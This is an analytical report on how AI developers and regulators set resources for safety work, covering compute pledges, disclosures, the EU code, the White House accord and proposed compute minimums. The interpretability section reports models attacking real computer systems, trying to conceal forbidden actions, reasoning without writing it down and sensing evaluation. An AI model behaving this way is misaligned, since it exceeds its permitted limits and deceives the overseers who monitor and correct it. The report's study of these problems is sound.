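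The framework better explains what happened to Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had published the first version of the framework in December 2023, long before it had a model like this, so its managers had accepted the principle when they had little to give up for it.

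The trigger was also unusual for a safety budget. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous. James, an intern at a social platform, had to show that the platform was harming people before the company would change anything. Under a rule like OpenAI's, uncertainty about a risk increases spending on safety.

This promise held when the compute pledge did not, partly because breaking it would have been conspicuous. The framework links a specific consequence to a fairly specific ability that staff can test for, and OpenAI had announced publicly that it could not rule the ability out. By contrast, nobody outside the company could see when it missed the 20 percent compute pledge, and even the team didn't know how to calculate the figure. The incident only weeks before also contributed. Since leadership can overrule its safety advisers, the framework alone might have produced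 a narrower response.

Outside pressure is harder to assess. Siddiqui reports that by September, former researchers' warnings about OpenAI had gone viral, employees had resigned, and Altman had talked at a staff meeting about pausing jointly with rival companies. Most public evidence of this pressure dates from after the August decisions. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident could have hurt the sale, but so could a long delay.

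OpenAI faced competitive pressure not to pause. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had just argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. OpenAI paused anyway, which is some evidence that it took the risk seriously. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said the market would partly determine how long it lasted.

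The incident seems the most likely reason for the general monitoring cost, and the framework seems the most likely reason for the restrictions on Astra. As at Microsoft, a visible failure freed up resources that earlier warnings had not. But OpenAI also acted on a test result before Astra had caused any known harm.

### The people who left

Compute is of little use to a safety team without researchers. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the company that April. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of very capable AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, had both left by then. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up."

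Losing 14 of 30 people within months is a lot, since a group of that size would lose four or five in a full year if ordinary turnover were 15 percent. But the number is one critic's estimate, and Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. It also doesn't measure the budget, because OpenAI may have kept the positions open and failed to fill them, or given them to other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

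Some researchers stayed and continued similar projects elsewhere in the company. OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment staff into its wider research division. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* discusses this change while granting that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training the main models may find it easier to influence them and share their compute, but harder to keep working on a problem that won't matter for the next release. Outsiders can also no longer count how many people or chips the problem gets.

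The departures are better evidence that the pledge failed to make these researchers want to stay. They had accepted jobs partly because of a plan that needed a great deal of compute, and some of them could get more of it, or at least more say over it, at another company. A company that refuses compute requests to save chips in one quarter can therefore lose people it can't easily replace when it decides to spend more.

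OpenAI faced this problem again in 2026. The Next Web cites an Axios report that the company had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff around the time it was expanding its monitoring. Former employees' warnings may have helped the remaining staff get safety spending approved. The monitoring can keep running after a researcher resigns, but OpenAI still needs experienced people to decide which models it should cover and whether the evidence is good enough to resume a run.

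## Anthropic's published share of compute for safety

OpenAI promised safety work a share of its compute without settling how to measure it, while Anthropic has made no such promise but has published a measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, dated September 17, 2026, describes how the company divided its research compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, and research driven by AI itself took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

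Anthropic published the figure just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Such a plan needs numbers that outsiders can check, and Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process," as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic was not publishing the figure to defend a budget. The 6 percent is the share of compute that safety work used, and it doesn't show how much safety teams requested or how often managers refused them.

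### Eight days in July

The percentage leaves out compute used to serve customers. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute, safety research would use 3 percent of the total. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered a fifth of all the compute it had secured by then, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Eight days is also a short period for measuring work that comes in bursts. Suppose a safety team uses 3 percent of research compute in most weeks but runs a large experiment every fourth week that raises its share to 15 percent. Its average is 6 percent, but a one-week snapshot would show either 3 or 15 percent. Other teams' work can also change the figure. If a company has 1,000 research chips, with 60 on safety, and adds 500 for a big training run, safety's share drops from 6 to 4 percent even though the safety team still has 60 chips. A series of weekly figures would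 reduce most of these distortions.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The research group METR had an early form of such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The same reasoning could easily apply to details of compute use.

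### What counts as safety work

As with OpenAI's pledge, the figure depends on what counts as safety work. The hardest projects to classify are those that make a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions more reliably.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any work that improves a model's capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Companies would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, and a mix of AI and human reviewers would classify it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label too much as capability work than too little. A strict definition makes sense for people who want to slow AI down, because a loose one would let companies relabel the work they are supposed to cut. But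 a strict count would understate how much effort goes into safety.

Dean and Larsen illustrate their method with an invented company. It spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 4 percent on other research and 4 percent on classifiers that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers. If all the other research is safety research, the same company could report any of these figures:

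| What counts as safety | Measured against | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4 percent |
| Research only | Research compute | 5.9 percent |
| Research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8 percent |
| Research and misuse classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11 percent |

The choice of definition alone makes nearly a threefold difference here. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can also misclassify work without intending to deceive, since managers who know that a number will become public have a reason to describe mixed projects in the way that improves it. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure to cheat. If they mean 6 percentage points of a company's compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole estimate for safety. Audited disclosures, which Lifland (2026) recommends in *Verified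 Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would therefore reveal a large shift in a company's effort more reliably than a small one.

### Chips, people and money

Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models. Safety can therefore have a low share of a company's compute but a much higher share of its staff. For example, a fifth of a company's researchers might work on safety and use 6 percent of its research compute.

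| | Safety | Other research | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 800 | 20 percent |
| Cost of staff | $200 million | $800 million | 20 percent |
| Cost of compute | $540 million | $8.46 billion | 6 percent |
| Total spending | $740 million | $9.26 billion | 7.4 percent |

This company could describe safety as 20, 6 or 7.4 percent of its research. If compute cost only $1 billion and safety's shares of staff and chips stayed the same, safety would get 13 percent of the spending.

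Each safety researcher in the example has $2.7 million of compute a year, while a colleague elsewhere has $10.6 million. Whether that holds the safety team back depends on its work. Researchers who write tests for dangerous behavior or read transcripts may have all the compute they can use, but those who need to retrain a large model ten times to find the source of an unwanted behavior could probably use more.

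Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety research followed that formula, spending $540 million to double the team's compute would raise its output by 37 percent. If the exponents were 0.9 for labor and 0.1 for compute, the same spending would raise output by only 7 percent. Nobody seems to know the exponent for safety research, and it surely differs between projects. The formula also implies that more compute always helps, which can't be right for a team that has no more experiments to run.

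Some safety projects are very cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

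But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Finding and fixing the cause would presumably require experiments on much larger models, where compute is expensive. A safety team could get plenty of results from small experiments and still lack the compute to test them at production scale. The experiment also suggests that staff share will become a worse measure of effort over time. When agents do the research, a team can do more of it without hiring anyone, and its compute determines how many agents it can run.

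Internal records could show whether 6 percent is enough. Compute probably limits safety researchers if managers refuse half of their requests and approved jobs wait three weeks, but probably not if they get nearly everything they request and their jobs start within hours. Even when the waits are long, capability teams may be waiting just as long. Teams also stop requesting what they expect managers to refuse, so it would help to know which experiments researchers dropped or shrank before they applied. The best evidence would come from giving a few safety teams much more compute for several months and checking whether they produce anything they couldn't have produced before.

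If safety teams do need more chips, those chips have to come from other work. Suppose a company with 1,000 research chips doubles safety's allocation from 60 to 120. Safety's share of research compute rises to 12 percent if the extra chips come from capability research and to 11.3 percent if they come from serving customers. The published figures would look almost the same, but only taking chips from capability research slows the development of more capable models.

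Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare these two sources of safety compute, capability research and customers. Taking chips from capability research sacrifices less when finishing the period of rapid AI progress would do little for customers, and taking them from customers sacrifices less when it would do a lot for them. In the baseline version, taking extra safety compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by at most one percentage point. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which is what companies know least about. Still, the model weakens a company's argument that more safety compute must mean slower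 research. Rao said Anthropic protects a minimum amount of compute for model development even when it is short of capacity, so its customers already give way to some extent.

### The case to investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to explain itself to a new audience. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the company tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation. It is therefore legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

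A safety team at such a company can cite losses to outsiders, an argument that would have been weak at Meta. Suppose delaying a product would cost $300 million in revenue, save the company $100 million in expected losses and save everyone else $1 billion. If the company counts only its own revenue and losses, it should release the product. Anthropic's directors can count the $1 billion and approve the delay, and investors knew when they bought shares that the directors might do so. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't fix their weights. Directors who gave outsiders' losses a weight of 10 percent would count only $100 million of them and release the product. The legal form makes safety spending easier to defend, but it doesn't determine whether safety should get 6 percent of research compute or 20 percent.

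The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board. Through a company they organized, Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other stockholder matters, so outside investors who thought Anthropic spent too much on safety could not outvote them on those matters.

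*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body." If that is right, safety spending at Anthropic is protected mainly by what its founders believe, much as the Superalignment team depended on Sutskever's influence. The trust is also far removed from the daily meetings about allocating chips. Its power to replace directors might matter a great deal in a crisis, but it is a clumsy way to correct a quarterly shortage of compute for safety researchers.

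The filing seems to disclose less about what safety costs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety." On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. That limits the cost to shareholders, because rivals would be delayed too. Anthropic also presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan, and says it will lose to competitors without it. Under that plan, AI-driven work should take up more than the 12 percent of research compute it used in July. As far as Mowshowitz's account shows, the company has made no comparable commercial argument for increasing the 6 percent.

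The full title of Chakravorti's opinion article in Fortune, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), adds that the filing "says little about the risks to the rest of us." Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a prospectus exists to warn people who might buy the shares. But that purpose also means the document investors rely on gives little space to external harm, except where it might lead to a lawsuit, a regulation or a lost customer for the company.

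A lack of cash is unlikely to explain any shortage of safety compute at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A lack of chips is a more plausible explanation, since Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

### The interpretability team's shorter horizon

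Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Anthropic's team had long pursued a complete explanation by breaking models into parts people can understand and describing how the parts interact. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that researchers could succeed before models reached "an overwhelming level of power."

On December 3, 2026, the interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think.

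Lindsey says Anthropic needs interpretability now, to catch bad behavior during training and use and to understand it afterward. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents. Lindsey adds that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so monitors may have to look directly at the model's internal activity.

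The team had also learned which methods work. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic had published a method for this seven months earlier in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where it explained that its older tools had taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves." Monitors based on the newer tools already run in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

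Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure its progress. Two teams at different companies gave up much of the same ambition, which is some evidence that the problem was the ambition rather than one company's budget. But the teams learn from each other, which weakens this evidence. The first influential example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's change, is Anthropic's own work on whether Claude knows when it is being tested. The two teams may also face the same pressure. Andrew Dai said that Google researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions, although he was not talking about this team.

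A shorter horizon can make sense even if the evidence about methods and the budget haven't changed. Suppose research helps only if it is ready before models become too powerful to control. One project has a 60 percent chance of a useful result in a year. Another has a 40 percent chance of a result three times as valuable, but it takes four years. If the team thinks there is a 90 percent chance of having at least one year and a 70 percent chance of having at least four, the longer project is better, with an expected value of 0.84 against 0.54. If the chance of having four years falls to 30 percent, the longer project's value drops to 0.36 and the team should switch to the shorter one.

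The team's stated reasons give no sign of a cut in its money or compute, and most of the change happened before Anthropic filed to go public. The reasons are specific, and outsiders can check some of them, such as the incidents and the decline in readable reasoning. On balance, they make evidence and urgency more likely explanations than pressure to show results. But a team that supplies monitors for models already in use will find its budget easier to defend than one that hopes to understand neural networks completely, so the incentives and the evidence both favor the same change. Records of the team's compute requests before and after the change would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if they showed that managers had started refusing long-term projects that were still making progress.

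## Laws, accords and proposals that set minimum resources for safety

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much compute to devote to safety. When a government sets a requirement, a safety team no longer has to prove that its work pays for itself, because managers ask what the company must do to comply. The team can usually justify its resources more easily this way, but it may get only the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator.

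The invented chatbot company would lose $50 million in a serious incident. Its safety team now asks for $800,000 to cut the annual risk from 2 to 1 percent. A minimal program would cost $300,000 and cut the risk to 1.8 percent. A new law exposes the company to an expected $600,000 in fines unless it runs either program.

| | Full program | Minimal program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $800,000 | $300,000 |
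| Incident losses the company avoids | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Net result without the law | −$300,000 | −$200,000 |
| Net result with the law | +$300,000 | +$400,000 |

The company would fund neither program without the law. The law makes either program worth funding, but the company gains more from the minimal one, even though it would prevent only $400,000 of expected harm to everyone, compared with $2 million for the full program. The law's benefit therefore depends heavily on which programs satisfy it. A penalty that grows with the harm, like Taiwan's fine on Meta for each scam ad, reduces the incentive to choose the minimal program, but the existing rules on safety staff and compute don't set penalties that way.

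### "Appropriate resources" in the EU code

The European Union comes closest to setting a legal requirement for a safety team's resources. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) describes one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its chapter on safety and security.

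According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.1 of the code requires a developer to decide who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is done properly. Measure 8.2 requires the developer, overseen by its management bodies, to give those people "appropriate resources", including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute.

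The list helps a safety team because it names compute separately. OpenAI's Superalignment team had researchers but struggled to get chips, and a company in that position would find it hard to argue that staff alone meet the measure. But the code gives no number, so managers can call either 2 percent or 20 percent of compute appropriate. The Commission's publication does little to settle this because it concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification. It does apply the EU principle of proportionality, which presumably means that a developer whose models pose greater risks should provide more.

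Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show by other means that it complies. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a safety team at a signatory can cite those benefits to help justify its budget.

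The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. A €30 million safety program would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that fine by five percentage points.

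A finance department would probably doubt that any budget makes so much difference. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and critics say the Commission is enforcing the law too slowly and spending too little on it (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Its AI Office did send developers formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such a request could help a safety team more than a distant fine, because someone in the company has to write an answer.

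高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations. A safety researcher whose managers had refused every request for compute could cite Measure 8.2 in such a report, but the Commission would still have to decide how much compute was appropriate.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess them, and a committee of each company's board is to oversee the results.

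The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the main goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as nonbinding. The companies have until December 31 to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that board reviews and standards for the controls are due in January.

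Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. It does not seem to set a minimum headcount or budget either, so a team of five or a team of 500 could satisfy it. The deadline is four weeks after the announcement, so a company without such a team will probably reassign existing employees, possibly from other safety work.

The auditors may affect budgets more than the safety teams do. An auditor who finds that a control has failed doesn't gain from a bigger safety budget, as the safety team does, and the finding goes to a board committee that can overrule managers who refused the money. However, each company hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. The auditor also has to judge the controls against a standard, and if the January standards require only that a control exist, a company could pass the audit quite cheaply.

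### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but sets no minimum for staff, money or compute. OpenAI wants Congress to base national rules on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Those rules might require risk evaluations, but companies would still decide how many people and chips to use for them.

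SB 53 could protect a safety budget if a company chose to put a figure in its framework. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies use the framework to disclose how they divide their compute, because they want false reports to be punished. They see this only as a starting point and want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to financial reports or a regulation with stronger penalties. The case for moving them is strong, since a violation of SB 53 costs a company at most $1 million. A safety team like the one in the earlier example, with $540 million of compute a year, uses that much in about 16 hours.

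### Proposals for a fixed share

Some researchers would replace "appropriate" with a number. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The invented company in the previous section spent $740 million of its $10 billion research budget on safety, or 7.4 percent, and would have to spend about $3.3 billion to reach a third. Bengio later led one of the working groups behind the EU code, which doesn't set a minimum share.

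The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, made a more detailed proposal in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The plan's main aim is to slow AI development, and the safety minimum is one part of it.

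The proposal avoids the problem of defining safety research by requiring companies to publish it. By default, a company would have to release the results and code from all work that counted toward the 25 percent compute requirement, with exceptions for material such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to develop a better training method would pay the full cost and then have to share the method with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

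Requiring companies to publish can also make safety experiments less useful, because a company that must reveal its code may keep its best models and methods out of them. Lifland and colleagues therefore want to start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to about 25 percent.

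In November, Dean and Larsen of the same group proposed a different approach, which limits capability research to a share of compute, for instance 15 percent, and classifies each job directly. The company would first convert chip hours into a common unit, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour on a new one. It would then separate capability work from everything else and estimate how much compute stood idle. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, an estimate of its error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the report.

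A limit on capability research doesn't guarantee that the freed compute goes to safety. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute. The share for serving customers rises by 32 percentage points, while the shares for classifiers that check for misuse and for research that doesn't improve capabilities rise by only 7 points each. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay the most rapid period of AI progress by a year, but say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

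### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

Gan's comparison of customers and capability research as sources of safety compute also applies to a legal minimum. The model covers one company during a period of rapid progress, from when AI can fully automate programming until it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the company uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

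Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes all later progress less dangerous. The danger in any month is

[danger from existing models + danger from new progress] × e^(−S)

and adding up the months gives a total, H. The probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which makes the probability 75 percent.

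More compute speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of compute, the rate of learning relative to a 5 percent share is

½ + ½√(s / 5 percent)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from studying the models it already runs. Raising the dedicated share of compute from 5 to 15 percent therefore increases the rate of learning by only 37 percent, and raising it from 5 to 25 percent increases the rate by 62 percent.

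A regulator in the model then chooses the shares that minimize the probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. No stage of progress may come more than 12 months late, and customers may lose services worth no more than 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within those limits, if only customers give up compute, Gan finds these results:

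| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 75 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
| 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52 percent |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 percent | 51 percent |

Spending early helps because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in every later month. Using compute early also takes less away from customers, since models are still weaker then. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the last rule lowers it to 14 percent.

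These percentages come from a calibrated model and are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The 75 percent comes from an example in a proposal by Lifland and colleagues, who describe themselves as highly uncertain. They also guessed that strict safety rules could lower the figure to around 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, a 5 percent share must halve all later danger about every eight months. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well and calculates how much doing more of it would help. It also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months. In a version where danger continues, a rule with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

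The comparison between customers and capability research as sources of extra safety compute is probably more useful than the percentages, although it also depends on the inputs. In the baseline, customers are the cheaper source if they can use most of the compute that becomes available once the period ends, but capability research becomes cheaper if it uses more than 64 percent of compute at the start. Anthropic's registration statement implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. From those figures, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

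A small safety minimum could leave a company's research plans mostly intact, but a large one should probably take some compute from capability research, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the one before. If customers may lose 69 percent of their services, taking compute only from them lowers the probability of catastrophe to 30 percent. Cutting capability research as well lowers it to 21 percent or less.

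### Relabeling

A company that must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety can meet part of the requirement by relabeling existing work as safety work. OpenAI never defined the share in its 20 percent pledge, which left room for such relabeling, and a law would give companies a stronger reason to do it.

To address mislabeled projects, Lifland and colleagues propose publication, and Dean and Larsen propose random sampling. If a tenth of the compute in supposedly non-capability projects were mislabeled, 30 random draws weighted by compute would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time. Someone would still have to recognize the mislabeling from the company's own short description of the project.

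Publication seems to deter cheating better, because it removes much of the gain. But it doesn't suit some safety work. Researchers who test whether a model can help someone build a weapon shouldn't publish everything they find, and a system that monitors customers' conversations produces private output. Auditors could grant exceptions for both, but each exception requires the kind of judgment that publication was supposed to avoid. Lifland and colleagues think a version without publication is competitive with their own. In it, auditors would confirm that the work is safety research, estimate how much it could improve the company's models, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

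Some work makes models both safer and more capable, which is a problem even when companies label it honestly. Gan tested rules under which a regulator sets constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. As long as safety work did not also advance capabilities, the best of these rules came within 0.3 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with constant shares. When it did, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points in the version with the baseline limit on customers' losses, where customers can use all the compute that research frees.

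### Spending without results

A required share measures only what a company spends on safety, so a company can meet it with a wasteful safety team as well as with a productive one. A rule that sets a minimum for chips also doesn't require the company to hire safety researchers.

Lifland and colleagues partly agree. They would ideally limit the risk that each company creates, for instance to a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors. A company could meet the limit however it liked, such as by choosing a safer but less efficient type of model. But they accept that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A required share of compute for safety is a cruder rule, but it is much easier to check.

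They also expect a risk limit to reward work that reduces danger soon, and to give companies too little reason to do long-term alignment research. This may be the best argument for a minimum share, since companies can't justify long-term research the way they justify monitoring, by pointing to a launch that depends on it.

### One share for unlike companies

The companies that signed the White House accord have very different businesses. Nvidia mostly sells chips, Meta mostly sells advertising, and Anthropic sells access to its models. Even among model developers, a 25 percent minimum would require a company with 1,000 chips to reserve 250 for safety and a company with 100,000 to reserve 25,000, although both might need 500 to run the same experiment. A research company with no product would have trouble finding customers for 70 percent of its compute.

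Proponents reply that a uniform rule applies to all competitors, so none loses ground by complying. A rule can also depend on what a company's models can do. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), a little-read forum post by ptd, proposes that companies devote 25 percent of their compute to safety only once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The think tank IFP proposes that governments encourage companies, without setting a fixed share, to move resources out of risky automated research once that research passes a threshold. The resources could go to safety or to serving customers and building new applications.

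Triggers like these exempt companies whose models pose little danger, but the requirements may take effect late. The same post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top experts at a score of about 210, so a requirement that starts at 205 would cover only the end of the period Gan models, when the least danger remains for additional safety research to reduce.

The post takes its 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The comparison only weakly supports a fixed share, because nuclear regulators generally specify what a plant's safety systems must withstand, and the engineering needed to meet those requirements determines the cost. AI developers don't yet know what an adequate safety system would consist of, so nobody can work out its cost this way. A regulator that wants a minimum now has to choose a number on much weaker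 evidence and revise it later.

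## Evidence on whether hard-to-measure safety work gets less money

The case for a legal minimum for safety work is stronger if companies neglect work whose benefits they can't estimate. Practitioners report that safety work gets low priority. That could be because its benefits are hard to estimate, but it could also be because the harm falls on people outside the company or because the work achieves little for its cost.

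A hypothetical example helps separate these explanations. A company faces two risks, each of which it expects to cost $1 million a year. Payment fraud costs between $0.9 million and $1.1 million every year. A serious incident with the company's AI model would cost $50 million, and its experts put the annual chance between 0.5 and 3.5 percent, with an average of 2 percent. One team can halve the fraud for $400,000, and another can halve the chance of an incident for the same amount. Each would reduce the expected annual loss by $500,000. The claim is that the second team gets less money because its risk is harder to estimate.

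The comparison is fair only if the company bears the same share of both harms, spending works equally well on both, and the benefits arrive equally soon. Real budget requests usually differ in all these ways. Meta had good estimates of its scam advertising and still limited its response, so work on a well-measured risk can also fail to get funding.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The best-known theory of why people neglect unmeasured work comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In one example, a school pays teachers for their students' test scores. Teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills the test measures and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which it doesn't measure.

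In the simplest version of the model, an employee divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The employer sees only a noisy measure of the first task and pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each measured unit. The employee enjoys working up to a point, so they put some effort into both tasks even on a fixed salary. Beyond that point, effort becomes a personal burden, C.

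The employee adds effort to the measured task until one more unit costs as much as the bonus, and to the unmeasured task until one more unit costs nothing. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, more work on the first makes work on the second more tiring. A larger bonus therefore raises t₁ and lowers t₂. The employer takes this into account and sets the bonus at

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

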